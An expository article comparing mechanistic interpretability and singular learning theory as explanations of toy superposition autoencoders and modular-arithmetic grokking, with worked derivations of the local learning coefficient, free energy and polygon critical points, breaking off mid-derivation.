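# Toy superposition models and grokking in modular arithmetic: circuit explanations and singular learning theory compared

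## What the two small models are and what each theory measures

Mechanistic interpretability and singular learning theory (SLT) are two approaches to explaining what happens inside a neural network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability describe the computation that the parts of a trained network carry out. Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed SLT, a theory of Bayesian statistics, over two decades. Researchers who apply it to neural networks study the geometry of the loss, which measures how badly a network does at each setting of its weights.

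Both groups have studied the same two small networks. One is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and must store more features than it has room for. The other learns addition modulo a prime from part of the addition table.

### Two networks with known answers

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, introduced the autoencoder. Its input is a list of numbers, and each number stands for one feature, a property such as "this picture contains a dog snout". Most features are absent most of the time: each number is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list x by a matrix W, which squeezes it into fewer dimensions, and then expands it again with the same matrix transposed:

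x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here b is a list of adjustable offsets (biases), and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the compressed space.

With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features are nearly always active stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. If the features are rare, it stores more of them in directions that are no longer at right angles, which is called superposition. In two dimensions, these directions tend to point to the corners of a regular polygon. Superposition causes interference between features. In the smallest possible case, two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, +1 and −1. The input (0.8, 0) gives a hidden value of 0.8 and an output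 of (0.8, −0.8) before ReLU, which sets the negative entry to zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. The input (0.8, 0.5) gives a hidden value of 0.3 and a final output of (0.3, 0), so both entries are wrong. But if each feature is active once in a hundred inputs, independently, both are active together only once in ten thousand.

Modular addition wraps around like a clock, so 5 + 4 gives 2 modulo 7. For a prime p, the task is a table of p² sums, and researchers train a network on a random part of the table and test it on the rest. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, describe grokking, in which the network fits its training sums early, does badly on the others for a long time, and then improves on them abruptly. Researchers in both camps describe this as the weights moving from a memorising solution, which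 fits only the training pairs, to a generalising solution, which computes the sum for all pairs using an algorithm built on a few Fourier frequencies.

These models seem to attract people with rival theories because claims about them are easier to check. Elhage and colleagues put the features into the data themselves, so they could show superposition as the "ground truth" about a network rather than defend it as one possible interpretation. In modular addition, a researcher can check a claim about the network on every possible input. The autoencoder is useful for SLT because exact values of the theory's central quantity are scarce. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, told Filan that it used to take roughly one PhD student to work out the value for one model. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy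 Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues derived several such values for the autoencoder on paper and could compare their experiments with them. The findings may not carry over to large networks, and Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Features, circuits and ablations

Interpretability researchers explain a network's behaviour by identifying the parts that matter for it and describing what each part computes. The basic unit of such an explanation is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations (the values its units take for a given input). The term is still somewhat loose. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and were not overly attached to the one they had in mind. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field,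 Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a feature's activation predict the presence of the property and that raising or lowering it change what the network does.

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable step or algorithm. Barez and colleagues treat the network's computation as a graph, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. They define a circuit as a subgraph whose parts jointly contribute to a behaviour.

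The causal evidence comes from interventions, the simplest of which is ablation. A researcher removes one part of the network, for instance by setting its activations to zero or to their average, then runs the network again and checks how its performance changes. If a modular addition network relies on five particular frequencies, deleting those five should ruin its answers, and deleting everything else should leave them intact. The first test proves little without the second, because removing a part can make a network fail for many reasons.

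Barez and colleagues note that an analysis may find a real causal pathway and miss others, which makes it hard to tell whether the pathway would suffice alone. They also note that a direction that steers a behaviour may be only one of several ways the network represents the same thing. Both problems are much less serious in a network small enough to test on every input. But even in a small network, a circuit describes the network at only one moment, usually the end of training. It doesn't explain why training arrived at those weights rather than others that fit the data equally well, or why it took as long as it did.

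### The volume of good weights

SLT starts from the fact that many settings of the weights can give the same function. In the toy autoencoder, the output depends on W only through WᵀW, which is determined by the lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them, so rotating all the directions together doesn't change the output. This freedom exists everywhere in weight space, but a second one exists only where the network has dropped a feature, meaning that the feature's column in W is zero, and the bias for that feature is negative. The reconstruction of that feature is then zero for every input, so the bias can take any other negative value without changing the function. A network that has dropped three features in this way has at least three free directions of this kind, while one that stores all its features has none.

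Statisticians call a model regular if, roughly, every change to its parameters changes its predictions, and singular otherwise. Neural networks are singular, so some standard theorems fail for them, including the theorem that a Bayesian's beliefs concentrate in a bell curve around the best parameter as data accumulate. Freedoms like the rotation are less interesting than the comparison between solutions with different amounts and kinds of such freedom, or degeneracy, which Murfet considers central to SLT.

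To measure degeneracy at a minimum w* of the loss, take all the weights near w* whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the minimum, and call their volume V(ε). Watanabe found the law by which this volume shrinks as ε goes to zero:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted the law to the neighborhood of a single point, w*. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out, and λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerated error is halved. A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerated error falls, so many nearly perfect settings surround w*.

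Four small losses, each with its minimum at zero, show how λ comes out.

| Loss | Weights with loss below ε | Their length or area | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | w between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2) | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | w between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4) | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂² | a disc of radius ε^(1/2) | πε | 1 | 1 |
| (w₁w₂)² | a cross along the two axes | about 2ε^(1/2)(−log ε) | 1/2 | 2 |

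At ε = 0.0001, the weights with loss below ε form an interval of length 0.02 for w² and 0.2 for w⁴. For w² and w₁² + w₂², λ is half the number of weights. This holds for regular models in general, which is why counting parameters is enough in classical statistics.

For the cross, the loss (w₁w₂)² is below ε where |w₁w₂| < √ε. We can measure this region within the square from −1 to 1, starting with the quadrant where both weights are positive. For w₁ up to √ε, every w₂ satisfies the condition, which gives an area of √ε. For larger w₁, w₂ must be below √ε/w₁, and the area under this curve is √ε · ½(−log ε). The four quadrants have a total area of 4√ε + 2√ε(−log ε), and the logarithmic term dominates for small ε. The power of ε in that term is ½, so λ = ½, the same as for one weight with a quadratic loss.

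These cases follow a general method. A theorem of algebraic geometry, Hironaka's resolution of singularities, guarantees coordinates in which the excess loss becomes a product of even powers. If coordinate j has exponent 2kⱼ in the loss and exponent hⱼ in the factor by which the change of coordinates stretches volume, then λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/2kⱼ, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. For w₁² + w₂², substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and stretches areas by a factor u, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as in the table. Hardly anyone can do this calculation by hand for real networks.

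SLT's advocates call a region with low λ simple, which can be misleading. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-weight model, f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity sits at w = 1 with λ = 1/2 and the lookup table at w = 0 with λ = 1/16, so the lookup table is much simpler by this measure. They concede that the example feels contrived, and think low λ may be closer to the ordinary sense of simplicity in neural networks. Still, we can't assume that weights that memorise a modular addition table have a higher λ than weights that compute the sum, so λ has to be calculated or measured.

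### Free energy, or which region wins

The LLC matters to a Bayesian because it decides, together with the loss, where belief ends up. Bayesian learning starts from a prior φ(w), a spread of belief over all weights, and after n samples multiplies it by exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ(w) is the average loss on those samples. The result, suitably normalised, is the posterior. The free energy of a region is the negative logarithm of the posterior weight it collects before normalisation, and SLT gives an approximation for it:

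F = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw ≈ nLₙ(w*) + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior. The fit term in the free energy grows in proportion to n and the λ term only with the logarithm of n, so as n increases, a poor fit raises the free energy more and more relative to a high λ.

In an invented example, region A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 2, and region B has a loss of 0.08 and λ = 5. With 100 samples, the free energies are 19.2 for A and 31.0 for B, and nearly all of the posterior is in A. With 2,000 samples, they are 215.2 for A and 198.0 for B, and nearly all of the posterior is in B. The free energies are equal at about 1,040 samples. The shift, which people call a jump, is steep but happens over a range of sample sizes. The odds go from about 130 to 1 for A at 750 samples to more than 200 to 1 for B at 1,350.

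If the two losses are equal, region A, with the lower λ, is ahead at every sample size, and its lead grows as n³. The two small models differ roughly in this respect. The autoencoder's competing regions have different losses, whereas in modular addition the memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training sums almost perfectly, so Cullen and colleagues rank them by λ.

The approximation leaves out terms that grow very slowly with n or not at all, including each region's share of the prior. Chen and colleagues warn that these terms can affect the outcome when n is small. The formula also holds in the limit of large n, so experiments are needed to check whether it describes a given model at 500 samples.

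### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute the volume V(ε) directly for a network with thousands of weights, so Lau and colleagues perturb the weights and measure how much the loss rises. They do this using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which draws approximate samples from a posterior with little compute.

1. Start at the trained weights w* and record the loss there.
2. Take a small step that adds up three things: a push downhill, computed on a random batch of data and scaled by n/log n; a pull back towards w*, with a strength γ that the researcher sets; and random noise.
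3. Repeat this thousands of times and log the loss at every step. Discard the early part of the log, before the loss has levelled off.
4. Subtract the loss at w* from the average of the remaining values, and multiply by n/log n.

The result is the estimated LLC:

λ̂ = (n/log n) · [average loss near w* − loss at w*]

We can see why this works with the loss w². If we ignore the pull and let t = n/log n, the sampler visits each w with a probability proportional to exp(−tw²), a bell curve with variance 1/(2t). The average of w² is therefore 1/(2t), and multiplying by t gives 1/2, the right answer. The same calculation for w⁴ gives 1/4.

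In practice the estimate depends heavily on the sampler's settings. Lau and colleagues found that the step size matters most. If the steps are too small, the sampler doesn't reach equilibrium and the estimate is too low, while steps that are too large make the estimate too high or cause numerical divergence. The pull γ also has to be balanced. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the aim as a sampling region wide enough to capture the minimum but too narrow to include its neighbours, and an overly strong pull completely masks the shape of the loss. Multiplicity is another source of error. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, notes that for a loss shaped like the cross, the expected measurement at t = 10,000 is still below the theoretical 1/2.

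The best evidence for the estimator comes from deep linear networks, which are chains of matrix multiplications and among the few large models whose true coefficients are known. Lau and colleagues recovered those values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. Murfet was surprised that the estimator worked so well, but cautioned that deep linear networks are less degenerate than ordinary ones in some important ways. For language models, Murfet trusted changes in the estimate more than its absolute value, which seems sensible for any network whose true coefficient is unknown.

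All of this assumes that w* is a minimum. Weights from the middle of training usually are not, and there the estimate can be badly wrong. Cai works through the simplest case, a loss that is a tilted plane with slope g. The sampler slides downhill until the pull toward w* stops it, so the average loss along its path is lower than the loss at the starting point, and the estimate is negative, at −t²g²/γ. With t = 100, a slope of 0.5 and γ = 100, that is −25, even though the plane has no curvature and no minimum. A true λ is never negative, because V(ε) can only shrink as ε shrinks. Cai's own tool uses the variance of the loss, so it needs no reference value at w*, but it returns +25 on the same plane. Both numbers reflect the slope and the researcher's choice of γ.

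Researchers still estimate the LLC throughout training, with some justification. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) acknowledges that training checkpoints violate the conditions of the theory, but reports stable estimates when the pull is strong enough. It suggests an unconfirmed explanation, that the procedure may be measuring the LLC of some other function for which the current weights are at a critical point, where the slope is zero. Chen and colleagues got negative estimates at some highly degenerate points of the autoencoder, although the points still came out in the right order. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead measures local volume by how far the network's outputs change, which requires neither a minimum of the loss nor a pull. A curve of estimated LLC over a training run is therefore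 best read as a diagnostic, and as an estimate of the actual coefficient only where training has settled.

### Transitions over data and transitions over training

The invented regions A and B illustrate a Bayesian phase transition, in which the posterior jumps from one region of weights to another as the number of samples grows. Each sample size has one posterior over all possible weights, and the transition is a difference between the posteriors at two sample sizes, not a change in a network during training.

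A dynamical transition happens during a single training run, with the data held fixed. Chen and colleagues define it as a move from the neighbourhood of one critical point of the loss to that of another, with no other critical point in between. On a plot of the loss, it often appears as a plateau followed by a sudden drop.

Chen and colleagues distinguish Bayesian transitions from training transitions, though both occur on the same loss landscape. A Bayesian transition may have no counterpart in training if the two regions are far apart or separated by a ridge of high loss, because the posterior can shift its weight across any distance, while training has to pass through the parameters in between. They do propose that whenever training moves from one region to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Murfet said that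 the step from Bayesian learning to ordinary training has no rigorous justification so far. Training with small random batches sometimes behaves like Langevin sampling, which partly connects the two, and Cullen and colleagues rely on this connection to argue that λ is relevant to training. They use SLT to rank the memorising and generalising solutions, but attribute the timing of the network's move between them to the dynamics of training.

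The link was stated more boldly when it first became a research programme. In July 2023, Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden published *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, an agenda for studying how structure forms in a network, one transition at a time. Mechanistic interpretability usually studies features and circuits in the finished network, whereas they proposed to follow phases and phase transitions, as SLT defines them, through training. Their central conjecture was that most of what the deep learning literature calls phase transitions over training time are transitions in SLT's sense. They admitted that these transitions have an "unclear scientific status", since in physics a single particle does not undergo a phase transition, and a training run is much like a single particle.

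The agenda's backers reported that they had already verified the relationship by hand in the toy superposition model, and they listed completing that analysis as the first job in a six-month round of "sanity checks". Later checks were to include mechanistic analysis of the network at each transition, so they expected the two approaches to work together. They also listed ways the agenda could fail. Important structures might mostly form gradually, or transitions might be too frequent to sort, so large that each one meant reinterpreting the whole network, or so isolated from one another that they never added up to an account of the final model. One reader who otherwise admired the agenda objected to its focus on phase transitions, arguing that SLT's potential to explain generalisation deserved the central place with or without them. The same reader named the relation between Bayesian inference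 and actual training as a missing piece of the theory.

Two descriptions of the same network can be unrelated, so the founders' hope that the approaches fit together needs a test. The approaches are complementary if they answer different questions about the same network and each constrains the other, for example if someone could calculate λ from a circuit and the measured value agreed. They conflict if they imply different observations. If one attributes grokking to the size of the weights and the other to degeneracy, an experiment that changes weight size while holding degeneracy fixed should show which is right. They are incommensurable if no measurement could bear on both, which is a much stronger claim than that nobody has yet made such a measurement.

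## How interpretability researchers explained the toy superposition model

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know when a network puts features in superposition, and how it arranges them. In symbols, the importance-weighted error that training minimises is

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

### Why overlap can be cheap

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. For a linear version of the network, Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier result to show that the loss behaves like

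Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first term, called feature benefit, falls as a feature's vector Wᵢ approaches length 1. The second, called interference, grows whenever two vectors overlap, whether the overlap is positive or negative. A linear network therefore keeps the most important features, one per dimension, and drops the rest.

With the ReLU, the second term, interference, becomes Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)² for an input with one active feature of value 1. Negative overlaps then add no interference, and a negative bias can cancel small positive overlaps.

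Five equally important features can be represented in two dimensions by vectors of length 1 pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. If the first feature has value 1 and the others are absent, the five outputs before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative outputs to zero, but the two neighbours remain at 0.31. Adding a bias of −0.2 and lengthening the vectors so that their squared length is 1.2 keeps the first output at 1 and reduces the neighbours to 0.17. However, the bias makes a feature with value 0.5 come out too low, at 0.4, although its neighbours are correctly zero.

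A square would instead store four features as two opposite pairs and drop the fifth. When only one feature is active, the square makes no error on those four. Averaged over all five features and over values from 0 to 1, the squared error is 0.067 for the square, 0.064 for the pentagon without the bias and 0.018 for the pentagon with it, so most of the pentagon's advantage comes from the bias.

Sparsity matters because these sums assume one active feature at a time. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, about 20% of inputs have exactly one active feature and only 2% have more. If each is active half the time, 16% have exactly one and 81% have more, so interference between active features dominates. At 5%, Elhage and colleagues found a regular pentagon. With features of unequal importance, their networks stored the four most important as two opposite pairs when each feature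 was active 20% of the time, and all five as a pentagon at 10%.

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain the benefit of the ReLU in terms of variance. With two features in one dimension, every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. With a ReLU, the unexplained fraction approaches zero as the features become rarer.

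### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues used a model with two features and one hidden dimension to study when a network ignores a feature, gives it its own dimension or puts it in superposition. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied how often both were active from always to 1% of the time. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. They also analytically compared the losses for three choices of weights: W = [1, 0], which ignores the second feature; W = [0, 1], which ignores the first; and W = [1, −1], which stores both in opposite directions.

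Suppose two features are equally important and each is active with probability q. If the model drops one, the bias can supply that feature's average value, so the expected loss is the feature's variance, q/3 − q²/4. If the model instead stores the two as an opposite pair with no bias, it makes errors only when both are active, and each output then falls short by the smaller of the two values. This gives an expected loss of q²/3, so the pair has the lower loss whenever q is below 4/7. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls to 0.16.

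At the threshold, the optimum switches abruptly from one of the three settings to another, and the curve of the lowest achievable loss has a kink. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and explain in a footnote that they mean a "discontinuous change" in general, rather than the physicist's discontinuity in the limit of an infinitely large system. Each point of the diagram represents the best weights for data with a given feature sparsity and importance. The diagram involves no prior, posterior or sample size, so their phase change is not a claim about Bayesian learning. It is also not a claim about what happens during a single training run.

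Some boundaries are more gradual than the three-way comparison suggests. In a comment that accompanies the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the loss exactly for two features and one dimension, leaving out the biases. In places the best weights change continuously from one arrangement towards another, which explains a blurry patch in the diagram. McGrath also found an arrangement that the original comparison missed, in which both weights are about 1/√2 and the network does not distinguish the two features. This arrangement appears when both features are important and often active. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the diagrams and reported that they look quite different with activation functions other than the ReLU.

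In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) use the term in its stricter, physical sense for the same model. They trained networks on 10,000 equally important features, with 50 active on average, and varied the number of hidden dimensions. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with vectors of substantial length and one with vectors of almost zero length, although all are statistically identical. As the width grows, the fraction of features represented rises continuously to 1, and the transition is sharp only in the limit of a large system. In their theory, the critical width is proportional to E log(N/E), for E active features out of N. The transition in the two-feature diagram is a jump, but the results don't conflict, because Guo and colleagues vary the width and measure the fraction represented among thousands of features.

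### Fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions at many levels of sparsity. They divided 30 by the approximate number of features each network had learned. This ratio falls as the features become rarer, but it plateaus at 1 and again at 1/2, where features form opposite pairs that each share one dimension.

An average can hide a mixture, so they defined a dimensionality for each feature:

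Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The denominator is the sum of the squared projections of every feature, including i itself, onto the direction of feature i. For a pentagon of unit vectors, these are 1, 0.095, 0.095, 0.655 and 0.655, which sum to 2.5, so each feature has 2/5 of a dimension. In a plot of all the features, the values clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a shape.

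| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

They explain the shapes by analogy with the Thomson problem, the problem of how electric charges that repel one another settle on a sphere. If the represented features all have length 1 and the biases are zero, feature benefit is constant, and minimising the loss means spreading points over a sphere to reduce interference. Several of the shapes in the table are known solutions. The analogy needs one amendment, because five charges on an ordinary sphere form a triangular bipyramid, which would give each feature 3/5 of a dimension, but the networks have features at 2/3 and 1/2. These features form a triangle and an opposite pair in perpendicular subspaces,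 so features in one group never interfere with features in the other.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) later made part of this precise. The researchers trained 3,200 networks with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions. In nearly all of them, the features' dimensionalities added up to about the number of hidden dimensions, so almost no capacity went unused. They proved that if the sum exactly equals that number, the features must divide into groups in perpendicular subspaces, and the vectors in each group must cover all directions of their subspace equally (a tight frame). All the shapes in the table satisfy this condition, but so does a regular heptagon. Except for the simplest shapes, such as the triangle and tetrahedron, the condition doesn't single out one arrangement. It therefore doesn't explain why training ends in a pentagon rather than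 another arrangement that covers the space just as evenly.

The regular shapes also depend on the features being identical and independent. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the pentagon's features rarer, the pentagon deformed smoothly until that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others. Beyond that point, the lowest loss comes from dropping the rare feature and arranging the other four as two opposite pairs. Features that tend to occur together end up at right angles if there is room, and side by side if there is not. Three such pairs form a hexagon in two dimensions, whereas six independent features did not in their experiments. However, Chen and colleagues later showed that when inputs never contain two active features, a hexagon is a critical point with a lower loss than the pentagon. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* later encoded which words occur in internet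 texts and concluded that regular polytopes do not fully explain the geometry for realistic data, where interference between correlated features can help. Elhage and colleagues had thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly peculiar to their model.

### Jumps during training

Most of their paper is about trained networks, and they call their study of training itself a "brief detour". For the first experiment, they returned to the setup with many equally important features and picked one network in which every feature ended up in an opposite pair. They plotted each feature's dimensionality and the loss during training.

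The features stayed near one value for a while, and then some jumped to another, a few swapping places, rather than drifting gradually towards 1/2. The loss fell suddenly at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. Elhage and colleagues called these "energy level" jumps and suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger networks are made of many small ones. That is a big extrapolation from one plotted network, and they were much less confident that their results on training would carry over to real networks than that superposition would. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the jumps with little trouble, so they are not a quirk of the original code.

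The second experiment used six features in three dimensions, where the vectors are easy to draw. The features came in two sets of three, and those in the same set were always active or absent together. Learning went through distinct stages, visible in the loss curve, and each stage corresponded to a simple geometric rearrangement of the six vectors. The network first found a linear solution like that of principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which data vary most, and then moved to a better nonlinear solution. The run that Elhage and colleagues drew ended in an octahedron, with each feature opposite one from the other set. Other runs took different routes, some of them straight into an antiprism, and they guessed that the route depends on which arrangement the vectors are closest to when the preceding stage ends.

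The trade-off between feature benefit and interference explains why the final arrangements have a low loss. It doesn't explain why the loss stays flat for so long or why a run passes through these arrangements in this order and skips others that are nearly as good, and it doesn't predict when a plateau will end. Its ranking of arrangements also doesn't reliably predict which one a single run will reach. With two hidden dimensions, gradient descent often got stuck in a worse arrangement, so Elhage and colleagues had to fit each network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss.

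McGrath offered a possible mechanism. For some combinations of sparsity and importance, the loss for two features in one dimension has two distinct minima, and the weights might jump between them. McGrath saw no reason why larger networks should be different, but had solved only the smallest case. The mechanism also requires something to move the weights out of a minimum, since gradient descent goes downhill. A plateau could equally come from a saddle point, where the loss is nearly flat but still decreases in some direction. The two explanations can't be told apart from the loss curve alone. A year later, Chen and colleagues wrote that the formal status of such transitions had "remained elusive".

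### From data points to features

All these networks trained on an endless supply of fresh inputs, so they had no fixed examples to memorise. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same model on a fixed set of T examples. Each example had 10,000 features, and each feature was zero with probability 0.999, so about ten were active per example. They scaled every example to length 1. Most of their networks had two hidden dimensions and trained for 50,000 steps, using the whole training set at every step, with a weight decay of 0.01.

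When the number of training examples, T, was small, a plot of the feature vectors showed no clear pattern. The researchers then plotted the hidden vectors of the training examples and saw a regular polygon with T corners, one for each example. Each example had a dimensionality of 2/T, as expected for such a polygon. For large T, the feature vectors had the clear pattern instead. Five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon, and the network largely left the rest unrepresented. Intermediate values of T gave messier arrangements that the researchers found hard to interpret.

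Memorised examples can form a polygon with any number of corners, but independent features stop at about five. The difference arises because the bias that suppresses a feature's neighbours also distorts the feature's own value. The network can correct this distortion exactly for a memorised example, which always has the same values, but not for an independent feature, which can take any value between 0 and 1. If no two of the T examples share an active feature, an exact solution needs hidden vectors of squared length 1/(1 − cos(360°/T)). This is 1.4 for five examples and 46 for thirty, because neighbouring corners get closer together and the network has to tell them apart. With unlimited numerical precision, this solution works for any T. In practice, the hidden vectors lengthened as T grew to about 30, then shrank rapidly.

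As the training set grew, error on fresh data, averaged over four random training sets at each size, rose to a peak between the two regimes and then fell. Researchers call this double descent, and here it means that more data can make the network worse before making it better. Henighan and colleagues suggest, as a deliberately naive theory, that a network overfits when it treats single data points as features. This resembles the distinction between memorising and generalising solutions in modular addition, but grokking occurs within one training run, while the change here occurs across networks trained separately on different amounts of data. A Bayesian phase transition can also occur as the number of samples varies, but Henighan and colleagues examined where training ended for each training set size and did not compute a posterior or make claims about one.

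The value of T at which the change happens is less certain than the change itself. In a replication that accompanies the paper, the independent researcher Adam Jermyn saw the pentagon appear at T = 20,000, against 5,000 in the original, and could not find the reason. Jermyn also tested two explanations for the scale. If the polygon of examples breaks down because weight decay limits the length of the vectors, stronger weight decay should make the change happen at a smaller T, but it made no difference. If the network needs to see each feature several times in combination with different features, the threshold should depend on how often features occur. Networks trained at very different sparsities did learn features once the training set contained each one about ten times, though the match was less close with more hidden dimensions. Repetition can also favour memorising. In a set of 30,000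 examples, one example appeared five times, and the network represented it alongside four features in place of the fifth.

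## How singular learning theory explained the toy superposition model

Elhage and colleagues saw the loss of their autoencoder stay flat and then drop as its feature vectors rearranged, but they had no theory of which arrangements training would pass through. Chen and colleagues used SLT to look for one. They kept the network and simplified the data until they could write down the loss exactly. Most of their results are for six equally important features in two hidden dimensions, a network with only 18 parameters (two coordinates and a bias for each feature).

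### An exact formula for the loss

Every input in their data has exactly one active feature, chosen uniformly at random, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues' data approaches this distribution as features become extremely rare, if the empty inputs are left out. This setup leaves out part of the earlier account, because two features are never active together. The results can't depend on how sparse the features are, and the only interference is the false signal that one active feature produces in the outputs of the others.

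Suppose the active feature has value x, and its vector overlaps by an amount g with the vector of another feature, whose bias is b. That other output should be zero but is ReLU(gx + b). If g is positive and b is negative but smaller in size, the output stays at zero until x reaches −b/g and then rises. Averaged over x, the squared error is

∫₀¹ ReLU(gx + b)² dx = (g + b)³ / 3g

The full loss adds up terms of this kind, along with a similar term for the error in the active feature's own output.

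In the best pentagon, the vectors have a squared length of 1.37 and the biases are −0.28. Neighbouring vectors overlap by 0.42, so an active feature causes an average squared error of 0.14³/(3 × 0.42), or 0.0022, in the output of each neighbour. The error in its own output is 0.0114, for a total of 0.0158. But a pentagon stores only five of the six features, and the average error is 1/3 when the sixth is active. Averaged over all six features, the loss is 0.0687. A hexagon's error is 0.0482 on every feature, about three times the pentagon's error on the features it stores, but the hexagon has the lower loss because it stores all six.

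### Polygons as critical points

To find where the loss has zero slope, Chen and colleagues described each configuration by the lengths of its vectors, the angles between neighbouring vectors, and the biases. The angles have to add up to a full circle, so one angle can grow only if another shrinks. The loss therefore needs to have the same slope with respect to every angle, but that slope need not be zero. A regular polygon meets this condition because its symmetry makes all the angles equivalent. The researchers then solved the two remaining polynomial equations by computer to find the common length and the common bias.

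For five, six and seven corners there is exactly one suitable solution, and they found one for eight corners too. From nine to 203 corners, they found solutions only when the number of corners is a multiple of four. They also proved that a polygon remains a critical point when the data contain extra features that the network ignores. Near such a point, the loss is the polygon's own loss plus a fixed amount for each ignored feature.

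These k-gons, as they call them, come in variants. In one, a dropped feature has a positive bias equal to the feature's average value. With six features that average is 1/12, because each feature is active in one input out of six and has a mean value of 1/2 when active. Squares have another variant, in which one or more corners have such a large negative bias that their outputs stay at zero. Including these variants, there are 18 known families of critical points for six features. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete.

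SLT's theorems assume a smoother loss than the one at the squares. The squares' neighbouring vectors meet at exactly 90 degrees and their biases are zero, so a tiny change can switch an output on or off, and the curvature of the loss depends on the direction of the change. With only four features in the data, λ is 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5, depending on the side from which one approaches the square. For six features, exact values of λ are available only for the pentagons and the hexagon.

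### Counting free parameters

| Configuration | Features stored | Exact λ | Estimated λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 5 | 7 | 7.7 ± 0.9 | 0.06874 |
| 5-gon, spare bias positive | 5 | 8.5 | 9.9 ± 1.3 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 6 | 8.5 | 9.0 ± 0.6 | 0.04819 |

At these three points, the loss rises quadratically in every direction that changes it, so we can find the exact value of λ by counting those directions and adding 1/2 for each, as in the example of w². For the hexagon, only rotating the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 of the 18 directions count and λ is 17/2.

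A pentagon can also rotate, but it has three more free parameters: the bias of the dropped feature, which can take any other negative value, and the two coordinates of that feature's vector, which can vary as long as the vector stays too short to activate any output. That leaves fourteen constrained directions, so λ is 7. The hexagon fixes these three parameters, so moving to it raises λ by 3/2.

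The loss fixes the same three numbers when the pentagon's spare bias is positive. The sixth output is then above zero for every input, so any overlap between the sixth vector and another would change it. The loss is therefore lowest when the sixth vector is zero and its bias is 1/12. This network has learned only the sixth feature's average, yet it has the same λ as the hexagon. So λ measures how many numbers the loss fixes, which can differ from the number of features the network stores.

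The estimates in the table come from the sampling method of Lau and colleagues, and the ± figures are standard deviations across sampling runs. All three estimates are about one standard deviation too high, which is reasonable agreement for a coefficient calculated from a known arrangement of features. Agreement of this kind would make the two approaches complementary.

### When the hexagon should overtake the pentagon

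The hexagon has the lower loss and the pentagon the lower λ, so the free energy formula predicts a jump from one to the other as the number of samples grows. Their free energies are equal when

0.02055 n = 1.5 log n

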